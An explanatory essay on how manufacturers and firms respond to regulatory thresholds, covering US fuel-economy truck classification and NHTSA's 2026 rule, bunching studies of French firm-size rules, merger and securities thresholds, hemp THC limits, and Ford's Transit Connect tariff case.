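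No single slope is right for every vehicle, because makers can add a square foot of footprint in different ways. Moving the wheels towards the corners of an unchanged body raises fuel use only a little, but a longer and wider body adds weight and drag. Large vehicles already on sale tend to be larger in every respect, so a slope based on how much more fuel they burn than small ones allows for the extra fuel a bigger body needs. A maker can claim the same allowance by moving the wheels alone.

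Makers' response to a slope is also harder to detect than their response to a step. A step produces a cluster of vehicles just past it, whereas a slope shifts the whole range of sizes a little, much as a change in buyers' taste would.

Size-based targets also mean no maker has a fixed standard. Its required average is the harmonic mean of its vehicles' targets, weighted by production, so nobody can calculate it exactly until the model year's production is over. On the invented curve, a maker that sells equal numbers of trucks with footprints of 45 and 55 square feet must average 25.0 mpg. If buyers shift towards the larger truck until it makes up three-quarters of sales, the requirement falls to 24.1 mpg, even though the maker has redesigned nothing. Under the old system, the maker would have had to offset that shift. NHTSA's published figures for future years, such as 34.9 mpg for 2031,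 are therefore forecasts that depend on what people buy.

The 2006 figures are projections, so how much fuel the reform saved is uncertain. NHTSA expected the new system to save 7.8 billion gallons over the lifetimes of trucks from model years 2008 to 2011. Its earlier proposal, which had six steps, would have saved 5.4 billion under the same assumptions. The final targets were also stricter, so the difference is only weak evidence that a curve saves more fuel than steps.

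A fairer comparison comes from model years 2008 to 2010, when makers could choose between the old system and the new one. NHTSA set the two options to cost the industry about the same. It projected savings of 4.4 billion gallons under the old system and roughly 500 million more under the new, a gain of about 11%. That supports the reform, although NHTSA was estimating the effects of its own proposal, and each maker would presumably have picked whichever system was easier for its own fleet to meet.

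The agency also said that the higher truck standards left "no regulatory incentive" to design small vehicles as trucks instead of cars. This was plausible in 2006, because the size-based curve gave the smallest trucks the highest targets, which could come close to the flat 27.5 mpg standard that still applied to cars. But cars then got their own, stricter curve, which allowed a gap to open again between the targets for a car and a truck of the same size. By 2025 NHTSA was blaming the separate standards for the spread of crossovers designed to qualify as trucks. A curve smooths the targets within a class, but a jump remains between classes unless the regulator keeps their curves close together.

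### Two-wheel drive and four-wheel drive

From model year 2011, two-wheel-drive SUVs rated at 6,000 pounds or less counted as cars, and nearly 1.1 million vehicles changed class that year. Four-wheel-drive versions of the same models could still count as trucks if they had enough ground clearance. The split follows the wording of the statute's off-road exclusion.

The change took some of the most car-like vehicles out of the truck fleet, but it also split many models, with front-wheel-drive versions counted as cars and all-wheel-drive versions as trucks. Suppose a crossover gets 28 mpg with front-wheel drive and 26 mpg with all-wheel drive, and the targets for its size are 30 mpg for a car and 25 mpg for a truck. The front-wheel-drive version misses its target by 2 mpg, while the less efficient all-wheel-drive version beats its target by 1 mpg. If the maker persuades a buyer to switch from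 front-wheel drive to all-wheel drive, both its car and truck fleets move closer to compliance, but the buyer burns almost 8% more fuel.

Drivetrain is a particularly convenient feature for a maker to change because many customers in snowy or hilly places want all-wheel drive and will pay for it as an option. The maker may therefore profit from the part that moves the vehicle into the truck class, whereas raising a car's body by an inch only to pass a test costs the maker money. Customer demand also makes it difficult to measure how makers responded to the change. Truck sales rose steadily afterward, but they could have risen because makers promoted all-wheel drive to get the easier target or because drivers liked it.

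The reclassification also affects sales statistics. Truck shares for 2010 and 2011 are comparable only if both use the same definition. Otherwise, the number of trucks sold appears to fall by a million in a single year because SUVs were reclassified.

When NHTSA reviewed the tests in 2025, it considered whether all-wheel drive should still count as four-wheel drive, and left the definition unchanged. Four-wheel drive once usually meant equipment for rough ground, such as low-range gearing, so the distinction was fairly clear. The agency found that the two systems now share so much of this equipment, including locking differentials and traction control, that it could hardly judge off-road ability from the type of drivetrain.

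### The truck class from model year 2030

The final rule, which NHTSA published on 30 September 2026, narrows the other parts. It took effect on 30 November, but the new tests apply only from model year 2030. The agency had proposed 2028 but, according to the National Law Review, added two years so that automakers could plan. The delay also gives them more time to design vehicles around the new tests.

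The rule removes the test that let a vehicle qualify as a light truck because its third row of seats folds flat. It replaces that test with one based on payload and towing, because NHTSA found that some three-row vehicles are built for hauling and would otherwise have been reclassified as cars.

The rule also changes the off-road test, which currently lets a vehicle miss one of five clearance measures. From 2030, the rule drops axle clearance and requires a vehicle to meet the existing minimums for all four remaining measures: approach angle, breakover angle, departure angle and running clearance. A vehicle will no longer be able to make up for a low approach angle with high axle clearance. Almost all of the vehicles that met exactly four measures in 2024 missed the approach angle, so this change alone stops them from qualifying as trucks under the off-road test.

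A maker could respond by raising the nose. A reshaped bumper might be enough to bring a crossover's approach angle from 27 degrees to the required 28. But most vehicles that now miss this measure fall far short of it, and their makers would need to change the whole front end and accept more drag, which would offset some of the benefit of an easier mileage target. The approach angle is therefore a better barrier than the measures that makers chose to meet. It was already in NHTSA's rules as an optional measure, so the agency only had to make it mandatory.

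Streetsblog USA reported that the rule turns every SUV and pickup into a passenger car. That is wrong, because a pickup still qualifies by its open bed, and SUVs that pass the clearance or towing test will remain trucks. The outlet's other figure, that about 70% of vehicles will count as cars instead of about 30%, looks much more accurate. NHTSA's mileage forecasts allow a rough check. The overall average is the harmonic mean of the car and truck averages, so the share of trucks must be:

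truck share = (1/overall − 1/car) ÷ (1/truck − 1/car)

| Standards for model year 2031 | Cars | Trucks | All vehicles | Implied truck share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2026 rule | 65.8 mpg | 45.4 mpg | 49.3 mpg | 74% |
| After the 2026 rule | 40.2 mpg | 26.4 mpg | 34.9 mpg | 29% |

The mileage figures come from the National Law Review, and the last column is derived from them. If the forecasts otherwise assume a similar market, about 45 in every 100 new vehicles would have counted as trucks under the old rules but will count as cars under the new ones.

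This sorting explains why the truck standard, which rises by about half a percent a year until 2029, falls by 14.4% in 2030 before rising by 1% in 2031. The car standard falls by only 0.3% in 2030. When the crossovers leave, the truck class consists mostly of pickups and large SUVs, which could not reach an average based partly on crossovers. NHTSA calls 2030 a bridge year. The drop therefore reflects the change in the truck class rather than a sudden concession to pickups, though the standards before and after it are far below those the rule replaced.

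The average truck is allowed to burn about 52% more fuel per mile than the average car under the 2031 figures, up from 45% under the earlier standards. Part of that increase comes from smaller trucks leaving the truck category. For a crossover near the boundary, the relevant gap is between the car and truck curves at its own footprint, and fleet averages do not show whether that gap has grown.

Moving crossovers from the truck class to the car class also makes the boundary between domestic and imported fleets more important. Cars, unlike trucks, are divided into these fleets by how much of their content is domestic, and domestic cars have an additional minimum standard. A maker may be able to choose which fleet's average a crossover raises or lowers by changing where it buys parts. Goldberg found that makers were moving models across this line decades ago, when it applied to far fewer vehicles.

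### What a towing test rewards

NHTSA calls its new measure the light-duty work factor. As the agency's proposal described it, the work factor is a weighted sum of payload and towing capacity:

work factor = (p × payload) + (t × towing capacity), with t greater than p

A vehicle whose score reaches a set minimum counts as a truck, whatever its shape or seating. NHTSA gave towing more weight in the score than carrying because towing a heavier load requires a reinforced frame, more engine torque and a driveline that can handle the torque, as well as the stronger axles, suspension and tyres needed to carry one.

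The test will mostly sort vehicles by towing capacity, and would do so even if it weighted towing and payload equally. Among the vehicles NHTSA analysed, payload varied by about 1,500 pounds, while towing capacity ranged from zero to 10,000 pounds. The extra weight on towing widens that difference further.

Towing capacity is a better proxy for work than a folding seat. A maker can fit a folding third row to almost any large family vehicle, but it cannot make a small crossover pull a heavy trailer without changing much of what is under the body. An SUV built on a pickup's frame will usually have a high towing capacity already. NHTSA also argues that a performance test will not become obsolete the way a design test does, because it sets a required result and lets makers decide how to reach it.

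The test measures performance, which avoids questions about seats and floors, but its threshold can still go out of date. NHTSA derived the threshold from the 2024 fleet. If towing capacity rises along with engine power, which grew greatly in the decades that Knittel studied, more family SUVs will pass a fixed threshold each year, even if no manufacturer designs for it.

The towing package is the most obvious thing for a maker to change. It is often optional and can range from a hitch and wiring to better cooling, stronger suspension and a reinforced driveline. A vehicle might miss the threshold without the package and meet it with one. NHTSA wrote its definitions to prevent a maker from qualifying a whole model based on its best-equipped version, so each vehicle reported as a truck must meet the test as the first buyer receives it. The maker can satisfy that condition by making the package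 standard, but then every buyer pays for it, including those who never tow.

NHTSA expected this. When it chose the threshold, it used the highest towing capacity available for each model and assumed that makers would keep towing equipment standard on vehicles that need it to qualify. It defends this by arguing that a towing package only lets buyers use capacity the engine and frame already have, and has little effect on fuel economy. If so, adding a hitch does less damage than the changes it replaces, because it wastes some of the buyer's money but avoids the extra fuel a taller body would use for as long as the vehicle runs. This reasoning holds only for vehicles close to the threshold. An SUV that falls well short would need a bigger engine or a heavier frame to qualify for the weaker fuel standard, and would use more fuel as a result.

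Makers also supply the numbers that go into the score: each vehicle's own weight, its gross vehicle weight rating, and its gross combined weight rating, which is the most that the vehicle and a loaded trailer may weigh together. Both ratings are limits that the maker sets. An honest maker might have rated a vehicle cautiously because few of its buyers tow, and could raise the rating without changing any parts. Warranty claims and lawsuits should discourage exaggeration, but only if owners tow loads near the limit; otherwise, nobody may ever discover that a rating is too high.

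Payload has a different weakness because it is the total weight a vehicle can carry, including people, so an SUV strong enough for eight adults earns credit for their weight. At 150 pounds each, they weigh 1,200 pounds, more than half of the highest payload in NHTSA's analysis. The agency avoided measures that depend on the number of seats because makers could change the seating to improve their scores. In doing so, it accepted a score for carrying property that a vehicle can partly earn by carrying passengers. The effect is limited because payload counts for little in the overall score.

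### A boundary with no fine behind it

Congress set the civil penalty for missing a CAFE standard to zero in July 2025, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. A manufacturer therefore saves nothing in fines by getting a crossover classified as a truck, however far apart the car and truck standards are. In the three-fleet example, the truck classification was worth $143 per crossover under the old penalty. It is now worth nothing, so a $50 towing package would not be worth fitting just to qualify the crossover as a truck.

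Makers may still care about the label. The National Law Review notes that the standards still determine whether a maker complies and how many credits it earns, and that a later Congress could restore the penalties. Vehicles that makers are designing now may be on sale if that happens.

A maker that falls short of its standard can use credits from years in which it did better. Until now it could also buy credits from other makers, and companies that build only electric cars earned considerable revenue this way. Credits earned from model year 2028 onwards cannot be traded. AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026) reports that NHTSA issued a correction to make this clear on the day the rule took effect. Credits earned through 2027 remain usable for up to five years, but NHTSA expects their value to fall significantly. These changes matter little while there is no fine for missing the standard. But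 if a future administration brought back strict standards and Congress restored the penalties, a maker of large SUVs could no longer buy credits to cover a shortfall, and classifying its vehicles as trucks could become worth more than it was before 2025.

The absence of a fine also makes it harder to test the Transportation Department's claim, reported by Streetsblog USA, that the old loophole discouraged hatchbacks, wagons and smaller vehicles. If those models now return, the new boundary will not fully explain their return, because the penalties had already ended and the standards fell when the boundary changed. Their continued absence would suggest that buyers' preferences mattered more than the truck label, although makers may be waiting to see whether the rules last.

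NHTSA's forecasts also do not separate the effects of the new boundary from those of the much weaker targets. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports the Transportation Department's estimates that the whole rule will save makers an average of $1,289 per vehicle in compliance costs and add more than $1,600 to fuel costs over the vehicle's life. The department also expects Americans to burn 4.6% more petrol through 2050, about 121 billion gallons, than under the previous standards. Someone could support moving crossovers into the car class and still object to the rest of the rule.

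### The lawsuits

Opponents filed at least three challenges to the fuel economy rollback within days of its publication, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California leads lawsuit challenging Trump's rollback of fuel economy rules* (2026). California leads a group of 26 states, counties and cities suing in the federal appeals court for the First Circuit, in Massachusetts. The Natural Resources Defense Council filed in the Second Circuit, in New York. A coalition of environmental and consumer groups announced its own suit in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026).

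The main dispute is over how strict the standards are. The 1975 Act requires NHTSA to set them at the "maximum feasible" level, considering technology, economic practicability, other vehicle standards and the need to conserve energy. The states argue that the new standards cannot be the maximum feasible because they require lower fuel economy than new American vehicles achieved in 2021.

Much of the disagreement is about electric cars. The law forbids NHTSA to consider the fuel economy of alternative-fuel vehicles when it sets a standard, and the agency now reads this as requiring it to leave electric cars out of its analysis altogether. *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Rollback of Fuel Economy* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, replies that earlier rules, including those of the first Trump administration, counted the electric cars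 already on the road and then worked out what petrol cars could add. The states argue that counting existing electric cars does not require makers to build more of them. NHTSA answers that electric cars' very high official mileage had raised the starting point beyond what petrol and diesel fleets could reach. The comparison with 2021 depends partly on who is right, since the vehicles sold that year included electric cars and the new standards assume none.

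The industry has sided with the government. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors, Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, told the court that setting the standards aside would endanger investment in and development of hundreds of new models, as Jalopnik reported in early November. The American Petroleum Institute also filed in support.

The suits were still pending when the rule took effect on 30 November. As long as the penalty is zero, even a victory for the states might not immediately change much about what carmakers build. But if the judges threw out the rule without keeping its new classification tests, a folding third row would again be enough to make a family SUV a truck.

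## How bunching at a line is measured, and what it has shown

NHTSA's clearance figures could not show how many crossovers automakers would have built differently without the truck class. Economists study such questions by counting the products or firms on each side of a line and comparing the counts with a smooth distribution. This technique, the bunching estimator, works best when a rule covers thousands of firms and depends on a single number for each, such as headcount or market value. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from rules about companies rather than cars.

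### The bunching estimator

Suppose a duty starts at 50 employees. The researcher sorts firms into narrow bins, here one for each headcount. Firm sizes normally thin out gradually, so without the rule there should be nearly as many firms with 50 workers as with 49. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out a window of bins around the line because the rule may have distorted them. The usual choice is a polynomial:

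countⱼ = β₀ + β₁xⱼ + β₂xⱼ² + … + βₚxⱼᵖ + γⱼ + errorⱼ

Here xⱼ is the headcount in bin j. The term γⱼ is zero outside the window. Inside the window, it takes whatever value makes the bin fit exactly, so those bins don't influence the curve. The β terms alone predict how many firms each bin would hold without the rule, and inside the window γⱼ is the actual count minus that prediction. The sum of γⱼ over the window's bins below the line is the excess, and the sum over its bins from the line upwards is the gap, as a negative number.

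In this invented example, the curve is a straight line that drops by two firms for each extra worker, and the window runs from 47 to 52.

| Employees | Actual firms | Predicted firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 107 | 108 | outside the window |
| 47 | 110 | 106 | +4 |
| 48 | 124 | 104 | +20 |
| 49 | 178 | 102 | +76 |
| 50 | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| 51 | 70 | 98 | −28 |
| 52 | 84 | 96 | −12 |
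| 53 | 95 | 94 | outside the window |

The excess and the gap are both 100 firms, which is consistent with 100 firms that would have had 50 to 52 workers stopping at 49 or just below. If the gap were bigger than the excess, some firms might have closed or shrunk well below the line. Dividing the excess by the average prediction for the three bins below the line (104) gives 0.96, or almost one extra bin's worth of firms. Researchers use this ratio to compare populations of different sizes.

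To convert the width of a gap into a cost, researchers also need to know what each unit of reduction costs. In the earlier example of the weight threshold, the empty stretch above the line was 60 kilograms wide and each kilogram cost $15 to remove, so an outsider who knew both figures could calculate the $900 charge. Researchers can usually see the width of the gap but have to estimate or assume the cost per unit.

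The estimator also assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the rule. Managers who guess their headcount may write down 50 because it is a round number, so a comparison with years before the rule existed is valuable. The bins need enough firms to fit a meaningful curve, and a similar need for data makes it hard to tell whether AI models cluster below a compute threshold. The favourable side of a line is sometimes the higher one, as with Japan's weight steps, where bunching would appear just above each step.

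Even a perfect count cannot show whether the extra firms at 49 really stayed small or only reported fewer workers. It also reveals little about firms far from the line. A company with 500 workers must meet the duty too, but it would never shrink to 49 to escape it, so counting firms near the line does not capture the duty's effect on that company. Both problems matter in the best-known application of the method, to French labour law.

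### Fifty employees in France

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used the tax returns of French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and based its main estimates on manufacturers. Many firms reported 49 employees and far fewer reported 50. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size the next year, with 12% doing so, against 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

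They used a power law instead of a polynomial. Under a power law, the number of firms plotted against firm size forms a straight line on logarithmic scales. The French counts rise above that line from about 46 employees, drop at 50, and from about 59 follow a lower line with the same slope, so there are fewer firms of every larger size than the first line predicts.

The researchers used the lower line to estimate that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, partly offset by a negative fixed cost of 94% of one worker's wage. A firm hiring its fiftieth worker bears an extra cost of 50 × 0.023 − 0.941 = 0.209, or about a fifth of one wage. At 500 workers the same formula gives more than ten wages. Most of the estimated burden falls on firms far above the 50-worker threshold. The estimate depends on the assumption that the power law would have continued unbroken without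 the duties.

Garicano and colleagues put the cost to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb it. Most of the difference comes from unemployment. Their 2.3% estimate of the implied tax also depends on how quickly extra workers become less productive as a firm grows. When they tried other values for this rate, the estimate ranged from 0.7% to 5.9%.

All of this assumes that the reported headcounts are roughly accurate. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted each firm's staff from its payroll declarations and found that the spike at 49 disappeared. They used the same definition as the tax form, the average number of employees at the end of each quarter.

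Sloppy reporting can't explain the difference. Errors were common at every size, with only 10% to 20% of firms declaring exactly the right number of employees, but the share that declared too few jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Declaring one employee too few suddenly became more common among firms with 50, two too few among firms with 51, and so on, always by the number that brought the total to 49.

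The headcount on the tax form does not affect a firm's tax, and Askenazy and colleagues found that inspectors paid it little attention. The labour-law duties legally depend on a different figure, the full-time equivalent workforce over many months, which is hard to calculate and not public. Outsiders, such as a trade union looking for companies without a works council, can often see only the declared headcount. The share of firms with a council or trying to elect one jumped from around 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49. A firm with 53 workers could apparently escape the duty by declaring 49, and then keep hiring.

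Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, because workers are hard to hide and France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. But a firm can understate its headcount on the tax form and still list its whole staff in its payroll declarations, so it doesn't need to hide anyone. They also found that annual hours per worker rose by about 3.6% just below the threshold, which could mean that firms were using overtime instead of hiring. If those figures use the declared headcount, under-reporting would produce the same rise, since a firm with 51 workers that declares 49 appears to get 4% more hours from each.

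The spike at 49 therefore looks mostly like evasion, though some firms may really have stayed small. The cost to larger firms is less settled. Garicano and colleagues also found a smaller drop at 50 in payroll data, and say their cost estimate still holds because it comes mainly from the lower line. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compared firms on each side of the threshold and concluded that the threshold may have only limited effects on performance and growth, which would make the estimate of 3.4% of GDP too high.

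Splitting seems to explain a smaller part of the drop at 50. The drop appears among stand-alone firms as well as subsidiaries, so it can't come only from groups dividing themselves up. But it is smaller when Garicano and colleagues add each group's subsidiaries together, which suggests that some groups did split.

### Mergers too small to report

When a legislature moves a threshold far, researchers can study the cases that fall between the old line and the new one. Since 1976, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act has required companies to notify the US antitrust agencies before large mergers. According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, amendments effective in 2001 raised the minimum reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million.

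In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared mergers that the 2001 change made exempt with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. A recession or a boom in takeovers would probably affect both groups, so a shift in only the newly exempt group suggests that the threshold caused it. In that group, investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the lack of scrutiny.

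Congress had raised the notification threshold above most of these buyers' deals, so they did not have to reshape them to avoid review. Other buyers did shape deals to fall under the threshold. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) describes a cluster of deals just below it. The cluster moves when the Federal Trade Commission updates the threshold each year, so a preference for round prices can't explain it. A merger's price is easy to adjust because the buyer and seller set it themselves, and both may want to avoid a review.

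More mergers between competitors do not necessarily raise prices or worsen service, and Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that Wollmann had not measured those effects. Later research measured them for American dialysis clinics. *How to Get Away with Merger*, a summary of that research in Microeconomic Insights, reports that exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and reduced the quality of care. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have brought benefits of roughly $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. This answers Stapp's objection for one industry, but dialysis patients need frequent treatment close to home, so a small local merger can hurt them more than it would hurt most customers.

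### Disclosure rules and a line with little bunching

Many American securities rules apply only to companies whose public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, exceeds a set amount. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found significant bunching below three of these thresholds, which UVA Darden lists as $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. They estimated that each of the three rules costs a company near its threshold between 1.2% and 1.8% of its market value. They put the total cost for the median public company at 4.3%.

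A company can lower its float by borrowing money to buy back shares, and UVA Darden reports that firms mainly replaced equity with debt, without cutting investment. This bunching was therefore real, unlike most of the French spike, but the firms' actual business hardly changed.

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* covers only the $75 million threshold and finds much less bunching. None was detectable from 1993 to 2002. A modest amount appeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on financial reporting, nearly all of it between 2003 and 2009. There was virtually none from 2010 to 2015. The paper cites this as a reason to doubt claims that the rules are very burdensome.

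Little bunching could also mean that float is hard to control. Share prices move every day, and a company that borrows to stay under the line takes on interest payments and risk. The paper says that bunching alone cannot reveal compliance costs because nobody can observe the cost of managing float. Ewens and colleagues face the same problem. Their 4.3% estimate allows for obstacles to avoidance, and without that allowance it could be as low as 2.3%, so nearly half of the headline cost may depend on how hard they think it is to get under the line.

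Size thresholds elsewhere also show less bunching than the French one. Garicano and colleagues cite studies from Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India that found slower growth just below a threshold but little effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes. Noisy data could be one reason. When Garicano and colleagues raised the measurement error in their model from 0.15 to 0.5, the effect of the French rules became almost invisible on a chart.

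### Hemp products under the 2018 limit

Some products escape a rule without coming near its threshold. In 2018 Congress removed hemp from the federal definition of marijuana. To qualify as hemp, a product could contain no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight, according to STL.News' *Federal Hemp THC Restrictions Threaten Billions* (2026). The concentration of delta-9 THC, the compound best known for marijuana's high, serves as a proxy for whether a product is intoxicating.

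The 0.3% limit on delta-9 THC makes more sense for a dried plant than for a sweet. A five-gram gummy, ignoring its water content, could contain 15 milligrams and stay within the limit. Perez Uribe Guinassi reports in *Part of a federal ban on hemp products has now begun* that hemp gummies often contain 2.5 to 10 milligrams. The limit also did not cover other intoxicating compounds, so makers could chemically convert CBD, a hemp compound that does not produce a high, into delta-8 THC, which does. They could also sell flower rich in THCA, which turns into THC when heated.

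A bunching study would miss much of this, because products that had been made heavier or switched to a compound the rule did not count did not need to be just under the limit. A five-gram gummy with 5 milligrams of delta-9 THC has a concentration of 0.1%, a third of the limit, and a delta-8 gummy could contain almost no delta-9.

Congress rewrote the definition of hemp in November 2025 to count all forms of THC and limit a finished product to 0.4 milligrams per container. Because the limit is now an amount instead of a concentration, making a gummy heavier no longer allows it to contain more THC. Smaller packets won't help much either, since a single 2.5-milligram gummy has about six times the limit. The US Hemp Roundtable, a trade group campaigning against the limit, says the change could eliminate about 95% of the market, according to Legal Reader's *Federal Hemp Rules Restricting THC Face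 Pushback*. The group has reason to stress the damage, but the figure also suggests how heavily the industry relied on the old definition.

Only a small part of the new definition took effect on the original date, 12 November 2026. Mondaq's *A Temporary Reprieve For Hemp-THC Products… But What Now?* (2026) explains that a funding law signed on 2 September postponed the rest until 11 December. As of 4 December, the rest was still due to take effect on 11 December unless Congress intervened, according to MundoNow's *Hemp THC Drinks and Gummies Face 0.4 mg Federal Limit* (2026).

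The part already in force excludes cannabinoids (THC, CBD and similar compounds) that the cannabis plant cannot produce naturally. Hemp shops took this to mean that a compound is legal if it can occur in the plant, even when a factory made it. That reading would let them keep selling delta-8 made from CBD, and the head of one North Carolina retailer told Perez Uribe Guinassi that he expected "a pretty minimal impact". The Food and Drug Administration had not yet published the list of natural cannabinoids that the law requires. The postponed part addresses the shops' reading by also excluding natural cannabinoids synthesised outside the plant.

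### When gaming was large

Firms responded most where crossing the line raised their costs sharply, where the measured attribute was cheap to change, and where nobody checked the reported figure closely. The French data show how much the increase in cost matters. The duties that firms take on at ten employees are relatively light, such as paying social security contributions monthly instead of quarterly. Garicano and colleagues found that the sizes of firms around that threshold implied almost no extra cost per worker. Crossing the line has far greater consequences for hemp, because a product that fails the definition becomes marijuana, which federal law still classifies as a Schedule I controlled substance.

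Makers also look for the attribute they lose least by changing. Carmakers raised the body and left the nose low, public companies exchanged shares for debt, and hemp producers turned one compound into another. All of them kept most of what their customers or owners valued. A large penalty might have had much less effect if avoiding it had meant giving that up.

The clearest evidence about the effect of checks comes from the two French headcounts, which describe the same firms at the same time. The tax-form headcount, where mistakes have almost no consequences, shows a spike, but the headcount from payroll declarations, where mistakes can bring heavy fines, does not.

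Weak checks also allow firms further above the line to under-report their headcount, since writing 49 on a form takes about the same effort whatever the firm's size. Askenazy and colleagues found this under-reporting even among firms with more than 70 employees.

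## When building to the line is lawful

A French company that declares 49 workers when it employs 53 has misstated a fact, whereas Subaru actually raised the Outback. Ford's Transit Connect van falls between these two cases. For several years Ford shipped the cargo vans to the United States with rear seats, declared them as passenger vehicles, and removed the seats after the vans cleared customs. American customs law has long let importers design goods to earn a lower duty, and two federal courts disagreed about whether Ford had done that.

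### Ford's rear seats

The United States charges a 25% tariff on imported trucks. People often call it the chicken tax because President Lyndon Johnson introduced it in the 1960s in retaliation for European duties on American chicken. It covers motor vehicles "for the transport of goods". When Ford imported the vans, the tariff on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons" was only 2.5%. For a hypothetical $20,000 van, the importer would have owed $5,000 if it was classed as a goods vehicle and $500 if it was classed as a passenger vehicle, so fitting a back seat could save $4,500.

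Ford built the vans in Turkey and began importing them in 2009. At first their rear seats were much the same as those in the five-seat wagon Ford sold alongside them, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's decision in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). Ford then made the seats cheaper in two rounds. It removed the head restraints, the mechanism for tumbling the seat forward, and four of the seven wires in the backrest, and it stopped painting the visible parts of the frame. Its engineers concluded that the last changes did not affect compliance with federal safety standards, but the company never tested the seats with consumers.

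After customs released the vans, but before they left the port, workers unbolted the seats and belts, covered the footwell with a steel panel, laid a cargo mat and scrapped the seats. Customs found that removing a seat took less than a minute and covering the floor less than five.

Customs was slow to notice. From March 2010 to November 2012, it settled the duty on 477 shipments containing the vans at the lower rate and reviewed only 31 of them, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade. None of those reviews included a physical inspection by an import specialist. Customs discovered the scheme after officials reviewed one shipment as part of a colleague's training. In January 2013 it ruled that the vans were cargo vehicles subject to a 25% duty, and Ford sued.

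### Sugar, wool and pearls

Ford relied on a principle that goes back to *Merritt v. Welsh* (1881). A sugar maker had darkened its product with molasses during manufacture because the duty on dark sugar was lower, and the Supreme Court allowed it, provided that importers invoiced the goods truthfully and let customs officers examine them. Ten years later the Court again allowed this practice, which lawyers call tariff engineering, when a manufacturer mixed 6% cotton into woollen garments to escape the duty on pure wool.

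The principle works together with the rule that customs officers classify goods by their condition on arrival. In *United States v. Citroen* (1912), a woman had worn 37 pearls as a necklace before they entered the country loose, and she had them restrung afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the duty on strung pearls did not apply. It added that importers may not escape a duty "by resort to disguise or artifice", such as hiding good tobacco inside a bale of poor tobacco.

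Courts have drawn finer distinctions when importers split a product into parts. In an 1892 case, one importer brought in gunstocks and arranged for another to bring in the barrels. The Supreme Court treated the stocks as parts, which were subject to a lower duty than finished guns. Five years later, an appeals court refused the same treatment to stocks and barrels that had arrived on one ship for one importer.

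None of those cases involved a feature that the importer added before the border and removed after it. Heartland By-Products did almost exactly that with sugar syrup, mixing in molasses to avoid a quota and extracting it once the syrup was in the country. Customs first approved the arrangement, then withdrew its approval after American sugar producers complained. The trade court sided with Heartland. The Federal Circuit reversed in 2001, but only because it deferred to Customs on what counted as a "foreign substance" in syrup. In a separate opinion that did not bind later courts, Judge Daniel Friedman went further. He reasoned that adding and removing the molasses had no manufacturing or commercial purpose, so the syrup that crossed the border was a "fictitious product".

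### Two readings of one van

In 2017 the Court of International Trade ruled for Ford. It judged the van by its condition at the port, where it had seats, belts, carpeted footwells and child locks. The court held that Ford's later changes to the van did not matter and that, under the old cases, its wish to save money did not matter either. The court took disguise to mean trying to conceal what an article is, as with the good tobacco inside the bale. Ford had concealed nothing, and its seat, though cheap, worked. The court also declined to follow Friedman, because doing so would require customs officers to judge whether each manufacturing step was genuine.

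The Federal Circuit reversed this in 2019 because of the tariff's wording. The phrase "principally designed for the transport of persons" refers to someone's intention, whereas colour and wool content are facts about an object. The court therefore allowed evidence of why Ford had designed the van as it did, if it concerned Ford's plans from before importation.

Much of the van's structure still favoured Ford. It shared its chassis and drivetrain with the Focus, a passenger car, and had side doors with windows. The evidence about the second-row seats, which the court called "sham rear seats", was much worse for the company. Before customers ordered the vans or the factory built them, Ford signed a contract with a firm at the port to remove and discard every second-row seat. Workers used the sixth digit of each identification number to identify the vans to strip. Ford never sold a van from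 that group with a second row, and its brochures advertised up to 129.6 cubic feet of cargo space where the seats had been.

Because this settled the classification, the judges did not decide whether the seats were also a disguise. Tariff engineering therefore remained lawful, as the Customs Law blog post *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019) stressed. An importer may still darken sugar to pay a lower duty. The new risk applies to tariff lines whose wording implies a use, and the court described such cases as very limited.

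The seats could matter only because customs classifies a vehicle at the border. The fuel-economy test for cargo space applies at the first retail sale, and Ford had scrapped the seats by then. The same van could therefore count as a car at the port and a truck at the dealer, and get the lighter treatment both times.

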